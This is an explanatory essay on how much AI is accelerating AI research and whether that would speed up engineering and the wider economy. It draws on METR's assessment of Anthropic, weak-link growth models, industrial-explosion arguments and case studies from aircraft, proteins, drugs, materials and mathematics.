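METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret it, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

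Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

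METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models for its tests. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself. The 1.9 has better support than the 80 per cent, because it comes from scores that METR could partly publish, and others have already redrawn the chart. The 80 per cent rests largely on documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

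### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the growth of capabilities, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment and has not seen the full version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth in capabilities, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for total growth to double, because their contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

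Better algorithms require both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra thinks that after several months the speed-up needed to sustain it may reach about tenfold. She means that each researcher does ten days' work in one, which is worth more than having ten colleagues who must coordinate with one another.

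The same steps also work forwards, with algorithms and compute each supplying half of past growth and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find:

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If researchers at Anthropic get only two to four times as much done, which is compatible with Kwa's lower bound, AI makes capabilities grow about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, and something else must account for the rest of the doubling. The result also depends on the formula. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the pace of algorithmic progress could at most double, which would be too little to double capability growth. So if METR is right about the cause, compute probably limits progress less than that elasticity implies.

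Cotra sees support for her estimate in polls of Anthropic's staff. In October, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Staff answered them casually on the company's messaging system, and a gain for one person doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

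Even a literal fourfold gain would be extraordinary. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the claim about Claude Mythos Preview would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI and technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post describes that as very unlikely. The match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak confirmation, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

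### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure AI's effect on AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety commitments to the capabilities of its models, defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when capabilities improve, or seem about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI. A company can reach this threshold well before its progress becomes self-sustaining.

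Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed. It accepted that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

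By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, but that depends partly on which past rate is used for comparison. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of the past, while METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR says it may have been, the ratio relevant to the policy is below 1.9.

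Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, as faster researchers build models that speed them up further. By simple extrapolation, AI would then far exceed human ability within a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion.

Even the staff polls, the most optimistic reports from inside Anthropic, do not clearly show a feedback loop strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The reported gain doubled from about 6 to 12 in roughly four months, during which the index would have risen by about ten points at its new rate. That is about 7 per cent more output per point, roughly half the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is needed. However, the two indexes may not use quite the same scale, and casual polls can't settle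 the matter.

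## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of engineering?

Better AI gives a battery engineer better design software, but someone must still build the cells, wait while they age, and convince a regulator that they are safe. A 20-year project might consist of 8 years of design, 8 years of building and testing, and 4 years of approval. If AI makes design ten times as fast, design takes 0.8 years and the project takes 12.8. Instant design would save less than ten months more, for a total of 12 years.

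Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole project when only one part of it gets faster. If design takes up a fraction f of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast, which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). If design takes 40% of the time, the project can become at most about 1.67 times as fast.

The law applies to a single project. Cheap design would also let a company start ten battery projects instead of one. Each would still take more than twelve years, but after that ten times as many new batteries would reach the market every year, provided there were enough laboratories to test them all. Parallel projects help less when one builds on another. If engineers need test results from the first battery before they can design the second, running more projects doesn't shorten the wait for those results.

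### Weak links

To describe a whole economy, economists treat production as a set of tasks that are all necessary. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used this approach to study AI, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on it. Charles Jones, who devised the 1995 model of innovation, is an author of both. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

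Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. If σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the sum. If every task but one had infinite output, Y would equal the output of the remaining task. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the one with the least output limits the total.

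When σ is one half, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …), which is the same arithmetic as adding up the stages of the battery project. A lower σ makes the bottlenecks more severe than in that project, and a higher σ makes them milder.

Jones and Tonetti derive what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, while everything else stays the same. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). They apply this to software, about 2 per cent of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP:

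| Tasks with infinite productivity | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.3 | if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Their preferred value for the elasticity σ is 0.3. The gains raise the level of output once, but not its yearly growth rate. The results depend heavily on σ, and no elasticity estimated from past technology covers a change this large.

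Aghion and colleagues connect weak links with an observation by the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened in farming. Further gains in that industry then matter less. The same could happen to design if AI made it nearly free while testing stayed expensive.

Their paper also considers an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself until its cognitive ability becomes infinite. Output would still stay finite as long as physical tasks were essential. If AI instead takes over a tenth of the remaining research tasks every year, the number of human researchers available for each remaining task doubles in less than seven years, even if the total number of researchers stays the same. This gradual automation raises the long-run growth rate without producing an explosion. With σ below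 1, an explosion requires AI or other machines to take over every task.

American history supports the emphasis on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, the private sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Automating a task raises growth because machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. However, Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

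In simulations of the future, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if machines keep improving at their historical pace across the private sector. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast scenario starts at about twice the growth rate of the slow one, so it is unlikely to describe how the present economy will develop.

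Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth could accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), who criticises the simulations in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because automation would come sooner than Jones assumes. This disagreement is largely about dates, so an estimate of σ can't settle it.

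### How much faster research could go

Research can also be held back by the inputs that AI improves least. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how quickly a team with a fixed budget could make progress if AI improved enormously. About two-thirds of research spending goes to labour, and the rest goes to machines, materials and buildings. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, progress would be 2.25 times as fast if everything in that remaining third became infinitely productive. If AI could do only half of that non-human work, because microscopes and particle accelerators did the other half, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

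The 2.25 is higher than the 1.5 that the GDP formula gives for the same share and elasticity, because the team can spend the money it saves on its remaining tasks. If costs were proportional to time, instant design would free 40 per cent of the battery project's budget. Spending that money on the other stages would raise their budget by two-thirds. If speed rose in proportion to spending, the remaining 12 years would shrink to 7.2. Extra money can buy more test equipment, but it rarely speeds up regulatory approval.

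AI can also take over work that human researchers do now. Benjamin Jones considers a field in which machines already do half of all research tasks. If infinitely productive AI took over another quarter of the human tasks, progress would be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90 per cent of them, the limit would be 225 times. Tenfold progress would require AI to take over more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it was. If it took over 60 per cent, machines would have to become about a hundred times as productive as they are now to achieve tenfold progress. If it took over 80 per cent, they would have to become about ten times as productive.

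These limits depend on the elasticity of one half, which comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams with different people, not different machines. Benjamin Jones adds that his computer does a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics hasn't improved at anything like that rate. This could happen even with an elasticity of 1, which imposes no ceiling. Making a task with a weight of 1 per cent a million times as productive would then raise output by only 15 per cent.

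The limits also differ between fields. In mathematics and software, almost all the work is cognitive, so very capable AI might make progress many times faster. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that software is unusual because even the testing happens on a computer. AI can repeat the whole cycle of invention thousands of times without a physical test. Drugs and chips need physical tests, so every cycle includes a wait. An AI that improved itself only in narrow, computer-checkable skills would help drug and chip development even less.

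Even if some fields progressed ten times as fast, the whole economy wouldn't, because slower industries would hold it back in turn. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". But even a much smaller acceleration in productivity growth, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, would raise productivity nearly 50-fold over 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

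Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect far more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Their argument starts from Forethought's estimate that the cognitive labour AI provides grows more than twentyfold every year. Even at half that rate, AI would come to contribute more to technology than all human researchers, and its cognitive labour would then grow another millionfold within a decade. If half the rate means twentyfold growth every two years, the increase over ten years is about 3.2 million times.

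This conclusion doesn't require recursive self-improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to hold even if growth in compute stops soon and algorithmic efficiency improves more slowly than it does now. Other technologies could therefore speed up even if the AI research loop stays below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", and in a weak-link model this condition matters more than the amount of AI labour. If AI can take over half the human tasks in Benjamin Jones's example, progress is 8.2 times as fast when machines become a thousand times as productive, and 9.0 times as fast when they become a million times as productive. The extra factor of a thousand adds little because the remaining human tasks already take up nearly all the time and money.

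In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much greater intelligence would help with a particular task, and how soon. Experiments take time, data may not exist, and laws or customs can block a good idea. Allowing for such limits, he estimates that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

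Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, might make powerful discoveries in biology ten times as often. He bases this on the large share of the field's progress that comes from a few such discoveries, such as tools for editing genes. Small groups often made these discoveries, and some could have come years earlier. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up is less likely because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and his company sells the kind of AI it concerns. It is still more useful than a general claim that intelligence speeds up research, because he identifies which delays would have to shrink.

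### Shortening the physical steps

A tenfold speed-up would finish the 20-year battery project in two years, half the time that approval alone takes now. Reaching that pace would mean shortening every stage. Suppose the 8 years of building and testing consist of four rounds, each lasting two years, in which engineers make a prototype, test it and change the design. AI could shorten this work in several ways:

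- Simulation can replace some of the prototypes. If a program reliably predicts which cells will fail, engineers need to build only the promising ones. They must still carry out enough real tests to know when to trust the program.
- Better-chosen experiments can make each round more informative. AI might pick the test most likely to change the design, or recognise early that a test has already given its answer.
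- Parallel work can combine rounds. A laboratory can test four versions at once instead of one after another, unless the later versions depend on the earlier results.
- Robots can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. This shortens the steps that wait for staff, but not the chemical ageing of a cell.

If simulation and better experiments cut the number of rounds from four to two, and parallel work and robots then halve the length of each round, the project changes as follows:

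| Changes so far | Design | Building and testing | Approval | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Design ten times as fast | 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Two rounds of tests instead of four | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Each round takes half as long | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Approval takes half as long | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 |

Before the last change, approval takes up 59 per cent of the project. AI can prepare the documents, and regulators could review results while the tests are still running. Governments decide whether that happens, and some safety questions can only be answered by watching a product in use for years. Even with every change in the table, the project is about four times as fast as before, which is a large speedup but well short of the tenfold needed to fit a century of work into a decade.

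### Chips, factories and robots

If robots can build more robots and factories, physical work becomes part of the feedback loop instead of only delaying it. Forethought describes three feedback loops, ordered from digital to physical work. The first is AI software. The second is chip technology, which covers all the research and design at companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The third is chip production, from mining raw materials to running the factories.

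Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, then chip design, then factory work. AI companies can observe their own software work and collect the data to automate it. But chip designers often learn specialised skills from one another, at companies that don't build AI. Factory work needs capable robots, and AI has improved relatively slowly in robotics.

Forethought also estimates the chance that each loop would accelerate after full automation, and how far it could increase effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software:

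| Loop | Chance of acceleration by itself | Chance with the earlier loops included | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | about 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to keep accelerating, because copying a factory doesn't require new ideas, which get harder to find. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, output grows exponentially, and any improvement in the robots makes that growth accelerate. Forethought calls its figures very rough and leaves out regulation and conflict. In one scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly before progress slows, while the physical loops start later and accelerate gradually. Forecasters who saw only the software phase would overestimate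 how soon factories would follow.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, extended the production loop to all of industry in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They describe three phases. In the first, AI directs people doing physical work. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories without human labour, at first doubling in number about once a year. In the third, machines that build things atom by atom, much like those Drexler described, might double in weeks or less. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement may be stronger for physical industry than for software.

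A separate calculation in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also finds that physical output could double every year if AI and robots did all the work, compared with every few decades now. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how much steel, electricity and machinery the economy needs to copy its own equipment and how quickly it could grow. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with the estimate's author, argues that yearly doubling could continue even under heavy regulation and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

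An automated sector that began with a thousandth of today's industrial output and doubled every year would match today's output in about ten years. But the estimate assumes complete automation of physical work, which would eliminate weak links. The tables record purchases rather than construction times, so the estimate also depends on how quickly new plants could start work.

Robot production is currently growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year. This is about 30 times current output, which leaves room for almost five more doublings. Epoch AI expects the wait for new factories to limit growth before the supply of parts does.

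A rapid expansion of industry also wouldn't shorten every project. A thousand times as many robots could build a thousand times as many test laboratories, which would help engineers compare more battery designs at once, but the cells would still age at the same rate. An industrial explosion would therefore do much more to increase battery production than to bring forward the first battery of a new design.

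### Slow adoption and ordinary work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform the economy in years rather than decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Faster AI research speeds up invention, but adoption depends on how quickly companies, professions and laws can change, particularly in work where mistakes can kill people.

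Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. They also argue that AI can learn some things only by acting in the real world, where safety limits the pace. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, could not gather experience faster than they could put cars safely on the road.

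*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, makes a related objection to Amodei's vision of millions of artificial geniuses. It argues that even if they flooded the economy with new ideas, there would still be barriers to putting those ideas into practice.

The history of adoption is good evidence about when most people will use a technology, but weaker evidence about when the first working version will exist. A battery can pass its tests in 2035 and still power few cars in 2045. Unlike electric motors, AI might also help with adoption, by redesigning a factory or running a new company that has no old methods to replace. But it can't make voters, patients or regulators trust it sooner, and those are the constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor stress most in dangerous work.

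Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also object, but they expect AI to have very large economic effects, just not mainly through research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Epoch AI published in 2025, they argue that automating ordinary work would be worth much more. Research and development makes up only about 3 per cent of the economy, according to Benjamin Jones. If two-thirds of that goes to labour, researchers earn about 2 per cent of GDP, while all workers together earn about two-thirds. The market for automating ordinary work is thus over thirty times as large.

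Wages understate the value of research, because everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it. Erdil and Barnett respond that much productivity growth comes from more equipment and experience on the job, rather than from formal research. They also argue that an AI able to do everything a researcher does, including handling equipment and managing a project, could do most other jobs. They therefore expect broad automation to arrive before AI has taken over research completely, and much of the speed-up in technology to come from a larger, richer economy.

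This second answer fits the weak-link models well. If physical and managerial tasks limit research, automating them in research also makes it possible to automate them elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for fields where AI can do nearly all the research on a computer, because progress there could accelerate while most workers kept their jobs.

### Observations that would separate the views

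In an earlier review of the wider dispute, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought that high confidence in explosive growth was unjustified. They left open, among other questions, how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would matter, and how quickly automation would spread, all of which would have measurable effects.

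Project records would provide the most direct evidence. If MacAskill, Moorhouse and Amodei are right, teams that use AI should need fewer rounds of physical tests, and each round should get shorter. If design times fall sharply but tests and approval take as long as before, total times will level off near a minimum, like the 12 years in the battery project. A tenfold increase in new designs with no change in the average time to a working product would also suggest such a limit.

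Research budgets could give an earlier signal. In Benjamin Jones's model, a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of spending. If machines account for a third of spending, making them 10 per cent more productive speeds up progress by about 3.3 per cent. AI's share of spending falls as it gets better and cheaper at the tasks it already does, and rises when it takes over new ones. If a laboratory buys much better AI every year but spends a growing share of its budget on people and test equipment, the work they do is probably what limits its progress. Jones also suggests experiments that vary how well individual tasks are done and measure the effect on the final result, which would give an elasticity for each field.

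The main signs of an industrial explosion would be the doubling time of robot production and the time it takes to build a new robot factory. A fall in the doubling time from three years towards one would support Davidson and Hadshar's argument, especially if robots did most of the factory construction. Rising output from factories that people still build and run would be weaker evidence, because human labour would continue to limit growth.

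The order of events would help to distinguish Erdil and Barnett's view from the others. They expect AI to replace much ordinary labour before it fully automates research. MacAskill and Moorhouse would be less surprised than Erdil and Barnett by a burst of new materials and medicines while most offices and factories still worked much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect many of those inventions to take years to reach widespread use, so a forecaster needs separate dates for the first working version and for common use.

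National growth figures will probably be the last evidence to settle the question. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, income per person grows at about 6 per cent a year by 2030, against little more than 2 per cent in their slow one, a gap large enough to show up in ordinary statistics. But a single year of fast growth could come from a recovery after a recession or from heavy spending on data centres. Several years of fast growth in industries that neither make chips nor sell software would be much harder to explain without AI.

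## How much has computation already sped up other fields?

Some of the project records needed to decide between these views already exist, because scientists and engineers have been replacing physical work with computation for decades. Their fields can be compared by how much faster the computed step became and how much sooner finished products arrived. If only the computed step sped up, the rest of the project limits how soon the product arrives, as the project-time formula predicts.

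### Aircraft

Engineers once chose the shape of an airliner's wing largely by testing scale models in wind tunnels. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) replaces many of those tests by calculating how air flows around a shape. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a talk by a Boeing chief engineer, showed that the number of wings tested fell from 77 for the 767 to 11 for the 787, while the number of simulations rose 60-fold. Other counts for the 767 are lower. In a Boeing news release (2003), the 787 programme manager put the number at more than 50 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 787. Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gave 50 to 60 for the 767. By these counts, simulation cut the number of wings tested by a factor of four to seven.

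The aircraft themselves did not arrive sooner:

| Aircraft | Launch | First delivery | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 767 | July 1978 | August 1982 | 4.1 |
| Boeing 777 | October 1990 | May 1995 | 4.6 |
| Boeing 787 | April 2004 | September 2011 | 7.4 |
| Airbus A350 | December 2006 | December 2014 | 8.0 |

Boeing had promised the first 787 for May 2008, which would have made the project exactly as long as the 767's, despite the saving in wind-tunnel work. Most of the delay that followed had nothing to do with airflow. Boeing had given much of the design and manufacture to suppliers, who sent unfinished sections to the assembly line. There was also a shortage of fasteners to join the sections. In 2009 a test on a full-size airframe revealed a weakness where the wings join the body, which Boeing's computer models had not predicted.

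Airbus took even longer to develop the A350 than Boeing took with the 787, so the evidence doesn't rest on one badly managed project. But both aircraft were harder to build than the 767, because carbon fibre and other composites make up about half the weight of their structure, and they might have taken even longer without simulation. Boeing also used part of the gain from simulation to make the 787 a better aircraft. Ball's slides show it using about 20 per cent less fuel per seat than the aircraft it competed with, though new engines and lighter materials account for much of that.

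Ball presented a shorter development cycle as a target Boeing had not yet achieved. Manufacturers still had to prove an aircraft safe by demonstration, and he asked when regulators would accept a simulation instead.

### Protein structures and drugs

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to work out a single shape. AlphaFold, a program that Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape from the protein's sequence in minutes or hours. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many structures as laboratories had determined in half a century.

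The predictions also speed up the laboratory work. A crystallographer measures how X-rays scatter from a protein crystal but needs a rough model of the protein to turn the measurements into a structure. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tried AlphaFold's predictions as the rough model for 215 recently published structures. Their automatic procedure recovered at least half of the protein's backbone accurately in 87 per cent of cases. The same group later found that even some very high-confidence predictions differed from the experimental data, and recommended treating a prediction as a hypothesis.

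The number of protein structures that laboratories determine by experiment has changed much less. The Protein Data Bank, the shared archive of these structures, added about 14,000 entries in 2020 and only slightly more in 2023. These figures may understate AlphaFold's benefit, since a biologist who trusts a predicted structure has no reason to determine it again in the laboratory. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures, though the most active laboratories may also have been the first to adopt it.

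A protein's structure helps chemists choose a molecule that might work as a drug, but most of the time and money is spent after that choice. A new drug typically takes ten to fifteen years to develop, and only about one in ten of those that enter human trials reaches patients. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

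The tools had improved in the meantime. Scannell's group pointed out that DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s and that a chemist could make about 800 times as many candidate molecules a year. They attributed the decline partly to stricter regulators and competition from good, cheap existing drugs.

Scannell and Jim Bosley proposed another explanation in 2016. Companies choose drug candidates by testing them in cells, animals or computer models, but the results only loosely predict the effect on patients. In their calculations, raising the correlation between test results and patient results by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes a hundred times as many. Faster computation increases the number of candidates, but it improves the correlation only if someone also learns more about the disease.

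The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. A group that included Scannell reported this in 2020 and attributed much of the change to better information about which biological targets cause disease. Cheap sequencing helped provide that information, so computation may have contributed, though decades after companies began buying the tools.

Drugs designed with AI give a more direct test, although there are few results. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, took about 18 months to find rentosertib, a candidate drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. By the time the results came in, the project was more than five years old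 and still had to go through the large trials that regulators normally require. If finding a candidate usually takes four years out of twelve, cutting it to 18 months makes the whole project only about 1.26 times as fast.

A higher success rate in clinical trials would matter more. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had completed trials. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second, which looks for signs that the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. AI may therefore be better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which target a drug should act on, but ten trials are too few to tell.

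The most advanced case is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers relied heavily on physics-based computer simulation. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two large final-phase trials.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the fastest recent product, owed most of its speed to factors other than computation. In January 2020 Moderna and American government scientists settled the vaccine's sequence within two days of seeing the virus's genome, helped by years of earlier work on related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether it worked, the companies overlapped their trials, and so many people caught the disease that the trials produced results quickly. The physical and legal steps can therefore be made much shorter when people are willing to pay for it.

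### New materials

Late in 2023 DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals. It proposed 2.2 million structures, and the researchers listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Chemists previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the proposed structures independently, which is evidence that the predictions are often right.

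A stable compound isn't necessarily useful. Materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and actinium, which made them unsuitable for batteries.

A companion paper described the physical step at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mixed and heated powders while software chose the recipes and interpreted the results. The researchers reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. But Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had not made any new material. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements are mixed at random, not neatly ordered as predicted.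 The software couldn't distinguish the two arrangements using the X-ray measurements. The lab's creators replied that they had set out to show that a machine could carry out the synthesis. They added that a person could refine the analysis.

Even at the claimed rate of 2.4 compounds a day, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make GNoME's 380,000 crystals. Researchers would then have to find out what each crystal could be used for.

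In 2024 Microsoft and an American government laboratory described a more targeted search, in which software cut 32 million candidates for a battery material to 18 in about 80 hours. The whole project, including a working prototype that used up to 70 per cent less lithium, took less than nine months. This saves a lot of time at the start of a battery project, before the ageing tests.

Almost no measurements of finished materials exist. The one study that seemed to supply them was a 2024 MIT preprint, and MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. The preprint claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes.

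### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need physical experiments, so cheap AI reasoning should help them more than researchers in other fields. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. If the model spent three hours on every problem, including those it failed to solve, it used about 32 hours for each group of results.

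OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after one day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Such errors can spread because some of the papers build on one another. For example, the claimed proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed.

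About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lean shows that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people must still make sure that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet done so for the whole collection. Making sure is easy for a few results. One manuscript shows that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, cannot lie in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI has successfully repeated the check.

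A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found this in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen says in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) that the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

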